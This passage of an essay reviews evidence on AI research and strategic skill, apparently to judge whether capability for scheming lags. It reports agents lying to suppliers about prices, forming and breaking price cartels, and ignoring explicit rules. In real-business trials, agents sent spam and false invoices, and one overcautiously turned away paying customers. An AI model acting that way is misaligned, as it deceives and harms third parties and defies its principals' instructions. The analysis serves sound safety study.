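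OpenAI's next release, in October, covered far more problems. It included 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By that count, it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, noted in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

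A mathematician with 4,000 problems would have to choose carefully which to attempt, because each might take months, but a model can try them all. When attempts take little time and money and a computer can discard the wrong answers, trying everything partly replaces judgment about what is likely to work. This fails when each attempt is an expensive experiment, or when no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Even in mathematics, someone still has to decide which of the 372 results matter.

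### Running experiments and analysing the results

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

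OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two months later, reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that what researchers delegate also changed over those months, so the two figures describe different sets of tasks. The agents improved more than the figures suggest if researchers began delegating harder work, and less if researchers learned to delegate only the tasks agents can handle.

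In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model produces answers. These figures complicate the idea that models are good at code and bad at judgment. Agents failed most of the coding tasks even though code is usually easy to test, and they did well at monitoring experiments, which seems to require experienced judgment. Perhaps checking a training run is a fairly narrow task, whereas inference code has to fit into a large existing system. The size and context of a task may matter as much as whether its answer can be checked.

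Controlled experiments avoid the problem of changing delegation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The participants brought their own judgment, and anyone can measure running time within minutes. The result is good evidence that models have become better at helping with experiments, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 would have achieved alone.

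Speeding up an experiment doesn't necessarily speed up the whole laboratory. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

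Anthropic's description is more modest. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Both accounts are consistent with AI being a powerful assistant that speeds up a laboratory somewhat while people continue to direct the work.

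### Why real work looks harder than benchmarks

Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmark results with company data suggests that tests greatly overstate what agents can do at work. In the company data, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam used the same models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index to estimate that METR's method would give roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Faisal adds that the gap has about tripled since June.

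One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the index may be a poor basis for the comparison, since turning a general score into hours adds error. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the data. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so the comparison can't rule this out.

The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80% success. Suppose that 15% of the tasks that staff assign are impossible because the instructions are wrong or the idea doesn't work. A model must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the invented model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, this would cut the 80% horizon from about 13 minutes to less than 3. A fivefold effect would reduce a 33-fold gap to about sevenfold, which is still large.

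The human times also come from different people. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, and likens them to new hires. An OpenAI employee who knows the code might need 16 minutes for something that would take a newcomer far longer. Part of the gap may therefore come from using a faster human as the baseline.

Some of it is surely real, however. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be code nobody would want to use. Naam's figures are best read as a reason not to treat a work-week horizon on well-specified tasks as the ability to replace an employee for a week. They don't show that models are bad at research in particular, because ordinary software work is messy too.

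Epoch AI ran a more direct test, asking six models to do tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

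That last failing could be especially damaging. A model can improve a mediocre first draft if it recognises the faults, but running it for longer won't help much if it prefers that draft to a better one. Epoch AI's tasks are a narrow sample from one organisation, and its employees have the advantage of knowing what it likes. But the weaknesses resemble those Mollick saw in a 182-page paper that Fable 5.2 wrote for him.

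### Choosing what to do, and knowing when it is good

METR's November update includes a test of research judgment in which models had to design new AI evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. But it also says METR judged newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

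The two verdicts seem to conflict, especially given Faisal's headline summary that no model cleared the bar. Both can be true if the bar marks a reasonably competent design and METR wants a better one before its researchers spend time on it. On that reading, models' judgment has improved noticeably within a year but is not yet good enough to be useful.

METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR (2026) used a dataset of this kind, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. The test is helpful because it isolates one part of judgment. The model only has to tell how good an argument is, without producing anything or managing a project.

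METR has few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. A handful of tasks with human graders isn't enough to estimate a doubling time like the one for software. Researchers can therefore say that judgment lags behind execution, but not by how many months.

The most detailed evidence on whole projects comes from Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They chose two unpublished AI papers, so that models could neither have trained on the results nor look them up. They then asked each paper's authors for their main research question. Agents had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both without hesitation. The research team spent over a hundred hours reading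 the agents' logs to find out why.

The reviewers found several of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents dropped these quickly after testing them on poor or made-up data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Their AI-written reviews of their own drafts raised many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the existing findings and continuing unpromising lines of work.

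The agents in the logs also ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Following these rules doesn't require refined judgment, so some of what looks like poor judgment may be difficulty managing a long task.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covers only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The team is also known for doubting that explosive AI progress is near, so it recruited collaborators with other views. The group still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions and couldn't use feedback. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that the study tested each model together with OpenClaw, the software that managed its work. Better software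 might fix the budgeting and time-keeping without any change to the model.

### Is research judgment already strategy?

Research judgment and strategic skill overlap, but some tasks need judgment and no strategy. Scoring a philosophical argument involves no long-term goal, no plan to revise and no opponent, yet models are worse at it than people. Picking out the key finding in a set of results is similar. At least part of the lagging ability is therefore not strategic skill, and an AI could conceivably become good at it without getting any better at pursuing a goal for months.

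The failures in the six-day projects look more strategic. The agents dropped their main aim on the first day, left resources unused and didn't change their approach when the evidence went against it. A person running a company or a political campaign with those habits would do badly. But the projects had no rivals or changing conditions, so they test only part of strategic skill. Simulated businesses and games against opponents test more of it.

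Whether it is plausible that transformative research arrives before the strategic skill needed for scheming depends partly on how we classify judgment. Suppose first that judgment is simply part of research. Then models do not yet have full research skill, even if they prove many theorems, and they will take longer to become capable of transformative research. Strategic skill then has more time to catch up, which is why the lag vanished in one of the previous section's invented examples. The ordering claim could still be true, but the mathematics and coding results would be weak evidence for it, because they don't test judgment, the part of research that is in doubt.

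Now suppose that managing a long, open-ended project counts as strategy. Current AI, with very strong execution and weak strategy, then looks much as the ordering claim predicts. But an AI that could run a research programme without human help would already have much of the strategic ability that was supposed to arrive later, so there would be no period in which AI could do research independently but could not pursue its own long-term aims. The claim would hold only for research in which people choose the direction and AI does the rest.

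That arrangement already exists at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the question is whether it could be transformative. Kapoor and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose that AI makes everything except judgment a hundred times faster. If judgment takes up half of a researcher's time, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If it takes up a fifth, the project goes 4.8 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues use this calculation, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that a few slow steps could hold back overall progress, but a nearly fivefold speed-up would change the pace of most fields. The result depends on how much of the work is judgment, which nobody has measured well and which won't stay fixed.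 Agents that run a hundred times as many experiments also leave people with many more results to judge. A shortage of computing power could limit the gain further.

The evidence on research therefore best supports the version of the ordering claim in which people are in charge. This is also the least ambitious version, because the amount of human judgment available limits its benefit. That limit is serious for safety work, because designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, and METR's staff could not use any of the designs that models produced. This counts against OpenAI's hope that an automated researcher will also be an automated safety researcher. For now, models can contribute most once a person has decided what to test and how to recognise a good answer.

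## What models can do in long-range strategy

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people choose the direction of research and AI agents do much of the remaining work. An AI with its own long-term aims would have nobody to choose its direction, so it would need strategic skill. Researchers can test at least five parts of that skill: predicting events, keeping a goal over many steps, modelling other agents, allocating limited resources and recovering from setbacks. Models are now strong at some of these. They forecast world events about as well as professionals, and the best models can run a simulated business for a year. But when three leading models started fifteen real businesses in November 2026, every business lost money.

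| Part of strategic skill | What a good test needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting events | Questions about the future, so that nobody can look up the answer, and skilled people forecasting the same questions |
| Keeping a goal | Thousands of steps, with distractions, after a single statement of the goal |
| Modelling other agents | Opponents who have their own aims, remember past dealings and adapt |
| Allocating resources | Money or time that the model can't get back, and several competing uses for it |
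| Recovering from setbacks | Shocks that break the current plan at times the model can't foresee |

Few tests have all the features they need, and many lack a human score for comparison.

### Predicting events

The best human comparison is in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters assign probabilities to events in the coming months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. It then combines the ten best bots into one team and compares that team with the professionals. For a yes/no question, the bots' score is

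100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what really happened. If the bots gave an event 60%, the professionals gave it 70% and it happened, the bots score −15.4. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. By the formula above, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.25% less. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 one about 94% of the time.

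The bots nearly caught up with the professionals within a year of mid-2025, after falling further behind. They had scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the second half of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.03 in the first half of 2025, a trend that suggested the professionals would stay well ahead. A large lag in one part of strategic skill is therefore weak evidence that the lag will last.

The best people still have a small edge over the best bots. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Each bot includes a language model, but its human maker also decides how it searches the news and combines several answers into one.

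Other contests show similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI with people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. A month later, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind. He noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots then held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer, but AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished the Cup in first and second place.

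These forecasting contests test only part of the prediction that strategy requires. Their questions have precise answers, usually known within months, and the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. A strategist has to predict what would happen under several plans but will carry out only one, so nobody learns whether the predictions about the others were right.

### Keeping a goal for a simulated year

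Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, measures how well models keep to a goal by having them run a vending machine. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Latent Space that this is probably the simplest business possible. In the current edition, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

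In the simulation, suppliers may also overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Sales demand changes with price, weather, season and day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

Early models often lost track of what was going on. Web Directions' *Reality*, a summary of an interview with Andon Labs' founders, mentions a Claude agent that called the FBI. In that run, from the first edition of the benchmark, the agent wrongly assumed its orders had arrived and failed to restock the machine. It then declared the business closed and tried to report the $2 fee it was still being charged as a crime.

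Early agents did little better with real shops. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies, with agents making all the business decisions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the agents were weak at long-term planning and judgment and made no meaningful profit. In Project Vend, a joint experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money. Anthropic reported that a customer questioned the agent's 25% discount for employees, who were nearly all of its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. For a later version, the developers added a second agent as chief executive to keep the shop focused on profit.

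The leading models no longer collapse like this in simulation. Andon Labs finds that the best ones use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra holds the record with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, $10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The record has risen by about $822 a month.

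These balances are hard to compare with what a person would earn. IntuitionLabs' profile of Andon Labs gives a human baseline of $844 for the first edition. That figure came from one person playing under different rules, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is eighteen times better than people. An experienced shopkeeper with the same tools and a few weeks of practice might beat every model on the list.

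A model's general ability also does not reliably predict its rank. Claude Fable 5.2 roughly ties for the lead on Epoch AI's general index but came only twelfth on a year-long vending-machine benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also suspected throughout the year that it was being tested, and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It was partly right, since the designers had planned such events. Its low score may therefore reflect suspicion as well as poor strategy.

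### Bargaining, cartels and Diplomacy

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' vending machines at the same location and lets the models trade with each other. In four games between the newest models, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three earned less than they did alone. GPT-6 Sol earned 27% less but still came first, winning three of the four games.

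The models' negotiating emails are more informative than their balances. On day 200 of one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

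To tell such a lie well, a model has to work out what the supplier knows and choose a price low enough to help but high enough to be believable. This is a simple case of modelling another agent. It is much easier than maintaining a deception for months against someone who investigates, because the suppliers are simulated and the model can usually leave one and find another.

Some models made plans that lasted longer than a single deal. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor its dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games.

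Newer models don't necessarily behave this way, even though they probably could. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers and still made more money than any other model. Honest behaviour in these games is therefore poor evidence of weak strategy, because the amount of deception reflects a model's willingness to deceive more than its ability to plan.

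In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so any of them can break a promise. Meta built a system called Cicero to play it and described the system in *Science* in 2022. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. But a separate planning program chose its moves by predicting what each player would do, and the language model mostly wrote messages to suit those moves. Cicero is therefore good evidence that machines can combine negotiation with strategy, but much weaker evidence about whether a language model acquires this skill from its own training.

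### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Unfamiliar games test whether a model can plan without relying on remembered advice. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Chollet (2026), which introduced the benchmark in March, reported that people could solve every game and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

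Those scores are badly out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. The standard software carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. OpenAI's preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. The improvement was even larger when the model had little time to think, from 17.5% to 98.0%.

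Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures under the standard set-up were therefore memory failures. It could work out the rules and plan a solution, but its notes did not preserve enough of what it had learned. Any test in which an agent seems to plan badly needs cautious interpretation, because better memory software may remove the problem without changing the model.

GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here even after AI could solve the games. But the model was far more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas a human tester cost roughly $13 per game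 attempted.

The result may not hold for every developer's models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention requirement would have applied to the private games. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of a market or an institution.

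ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests learning over much longer tasks. Its 134 tasks would each take an expert 57.2 hours on average, and up to 320. They include scientific problems, large software projects, formal proofs, professional work, and eight games that people typically need tens of hours to master. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work locally at any time and submit versions to a hidden grader, which returns a score or comments.

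The average score over time closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has spent, S(t) is its best score so far, S_max is the ceiling on that score, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. As an invented example, suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and β is 1. The agent scores 30 after two hours, 51 after twelve and 58 after seventy-two. Most of the gain comes early, and the last sixty hours add only 7 points.

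The curve shows averages over many tasks. On single tasks, agents often got stuck for hours, improved abruptly or went backwards. ByteDance Seed found that agents did better when they continued from their earlier work than when they started over, so the agents were learning something from their failures. Across models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled about every three months.

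This is the best evidence that models can recover from setbacks, but the scoring makes recovery easier than it is in real life. Because S(t) is the best score so far, a disastrous experiment in hour nine uses up time but can't lower the agent's score. A company that spends its savings on the wrong product can't go back to its best earlier position. The 57.2-hour figure measures how much effort the work takes people, so it doesn't show whether the agents did it as well as people would.

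### Real businesses

Fable 5.2 planned a business for Mollick called Prebid Brief, which would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. The model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and it estimated a 20–40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the project because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor product. The plan assumed infrastructure that did not exist yet, and he did not know how the model would handle the many tasks involved in sales and marketing. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week could make up for what was missing.

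In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting and email. The agents had to choose a product, build a website and find customers. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the revenue and the rules: the agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

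| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. Its advertising came to only about $65 for each business. It wouldn't agree to the terms of service of websites that its businesses needed, and it read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and on these results it was right, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

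Fable 5.2 found customers but paid too much for them. Its business printing same-day funeral programmes brought in $338 but lost $503, the largest loss of the fifteen businesses. All of the sales came through Google advertisements, and Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its five businesses would have brought in about $1,640 in total, and their combined loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, ignoring the cost of making the extra products. This fits Andon Labs' view that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

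The trial covered only five businesses per model and ran in the weeks before Christmas, an unusual time to sell. Few people would make a profit within 77 hours of starting a company, so the losses don't show that people would have done much better. The published losses would be larger if they included the cost of running the models. The conversion rate is the most useful comparison because it depends less on how long the business has existed.

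### A failed day, step by step

An earlier trial shows in more detail how an agent fails. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol took over a simple, working iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had its own computer with full administrator rights, $350, a new email address and as much model time as it wanted. It was told to grow the business as much as possible, right away, and it had 24 hours.

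The agent began by making several sensible changes to the app's code. It then spent most of the day looking for a channel to promote the app. When it couldn't get one working, it looked for another, and it lied and sent spam along the way. After 1,129 tool calls, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent's balance had fallen by $99.50. The loss in Bottleneck Labs' headline is $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

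Memory is an unlikely cause, because the agent was still pursuing the same aim at the end of the day. Perception seems unlikely too, because about 80% of its tool calls were typed commands, which don't require reading a screen or clicking accurately. Its limited tools were part of the problem. A person who started with only a new email address, with no contacts or reputation, would also struggle to reach customers within a day. But the agent had money to spend and a working product, and it kept looking for the same kind of solution after the search had repeatedly failed. The main cause appears to be poor strategy, made worse by poor access and an unreasonable deadline.

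Seven other leading models did no better when Bottleneck Labs gave each of them $300 and 72 hours. None earned anything, according to *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Qwen had adapted to the block, but its new plan was worse and had no realistic chance of producing lasting income. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

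By December, Fable 5.2 could reach customers through advertising and sell them things they wanted, which got it past the point where GPT-5.6 Sol had stalled. But it spent more on each sale than the sale brought in. GPT-6.2 Astra avoided wasteful spending but barely looked for customers. The comparison is rough because Andon Labs banned cold outreach and supplied better business accounts. Still, the newest models seem to fail less because they get confused or stuck and more because they misjudge how much to risk.

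### How much of strategy these tests cover

The same line of models did well in a simulated business and badly in a real one. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the simulation, while its successor sold nothing in real life. This is partly because GPT-6 Astra had a year and its successor had only three days. But the simulation also removes some of the hardest work, because it supplies a machine in a busy place and customers who buy according to a formula. In the real trials, the agents were worst at finding customers.

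In most of the tests, the model also gets frequent feedback on how it is doing. The vending agent sees its bank balance every day, and its instructions state exactly what it should maximise. EdgeBench's agents can ask the grader for a score. A person trying to win influence in an organisation or establish a new field of research may wait years for a clear sign of success, and the signs along the way can mislead. A simulated year is also only a few thousand messages long, and the rules of the simulated world stay the same throughout. METR's longer time horizons don't provide the missing evidence about long-range strategy, because they mostly concern software.

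Even so, several parts of strategic skill no longer lag. The best AI forecasters predict public events a few months away about as well as professionals do. GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of small, closed games in fewer steps than most people need. The leading models can hold on to a clearly stated goal for thousands of steps, at least with good memory tools. They also bargain well enough to mislead a simulated supplier, but nobody has shown how they compare with a skilled human negotiator.

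Limited evidence from a few short trials suggests that models still lag at allocating real money and at abandoning a failing plan for a better one. How far strategic skill lags behind research skill therefore depends on the task. The lag is close to zero for short-range forecasting and unknown for a campaign that lasts months and gives little feedback. If scheming mainly requires the skills that have caught up, the claim that research skill can arrive first has already lost much of its support. The claim remains plausible if scheming requires a long campaign against people who respond, but researchers have barely begun to measure how weak models are at this.

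## Why training favours skills that can be checked quickly

The gap between research skill and strategic skill probably comes largely from how developers train models. A model improves fastest at tasks it can attempt millions of times, with a computer marking each attempt soon afterwards. This kind of training suits programming and mathematics very well but long strategic campaigns hardly at all.

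### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, which differed because a language model picks each word partly at random. A program then compared each final answer with the known solution or, for coding problems, ran the code against tests. Attempts earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The reasoning that led to the answer had no effect on the reward for correctness.

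The next step was to compare each attempt with the others in its group. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, its group-relative advantage A_i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then adjusts the network to make an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms in the method limit how far the model can move.

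Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this also happens when the scoring is too coarse to separate bad attempts from worse ones. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as *VERPO* (2026) does, reduces the weight given to rare successes but doesn't solve this problem. A model therefore can't learn in this way from a task it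 never completes.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million scored attempts in total. The model's success rate on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a later version of the model, that version improved mainly on the kinds of task it had practised. Its AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, but on two tests of answering open-ended requests, it gained about 6 points on one and lost about 4 on the other.

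Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that this kind of practice requires a model to be able to restart the task, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. He includes strategic tasks among those that lag because they don't meet these conditions. A month-long negotiation with a real company, for example, meets none of them.

### Too few outcomes, too late

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training environments in parallel, day and night. With ten-minute tasks, each environment produces 144 outcomes a day, or 1.44 million in total. With thirty-day tasks, the 10,000 environments together average about 333 outcomes a day.

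| Length of task | Outcomes per day | Time to collect 5.3 million outcomes | Successive rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,440,000 | 3.7 days | about 52,600 |
| 8 hours | 30,000 | about 6 months | about 1,100 |
| 30 days | 333 | about 44 years | 12 |

Running more environments would produce more outcomes in each round without increasing the number of rounds. The model has to learn from one round before it can try something better in the next, so a thirty-day task allows only twelve rounds a year. Starting the tasks on different days would spread the results out, but each result would still come from a month-old version of the model, and the training method corrects only for small differences between that version and the current one.

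The lengths in the table are how long an attempt takes, not how long a person would need. An agent can finish programming that would take a person a week in much less time, but it can't make customers or voters respond sooner.

Slow checks can hold back training even when they are perfectly reliable. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at those tasks than the model they started from. Developers have clearly made progress on this since, but software tests are much easier to speed up than a market's response.

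Research judgment, like strategy, is hard to check quickly, because nobody may know for years whether a research question was worth choosing. Training therefore favours quick, checkable work over slow, uncertain work, which includes some of the most valuable parts of research. This helps explain why models can be brilliant at proofs but poor at designing evaluations.

Models also learn less per unit of computing from long tasks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass/fail result provides at most one bit, and less if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Pretraining provides about three bits for every token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent that produces a million tokens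 before it receives a pass/fail result gets roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining provides for the same computing.

These figures are upper limits. According to the essay, partial credit can provide more than one bit, and a single bit about success may be worth more than thousands of bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Reinforcement learning has clearly worked despite its inefficiency, so the calculation is better evidence that learning from long tasks takes a lot of compute than that models can't do it.

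### Luck

Luck doesn't affect whether a mathematical proof is valid, but a good business plan can fail because a rival happens to cut its prices. The more luck affects the outcome, the more attempts a model needs before training can reliably favour the better plan.

Suppose one plan succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, and a group of 16 attempts uses each plan eight times. The worse plan will have more successes in about a third of such groups, and training will then push the model toward it. These errors average out over many groups, but a reliable comparison takes roughly 1,600 attempts with each plan. The developer's 10,000 environments could run those attempts in ten minutes if the tasks were short, but would need a month if each task took thirty days.

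### Which decision deserves the credit

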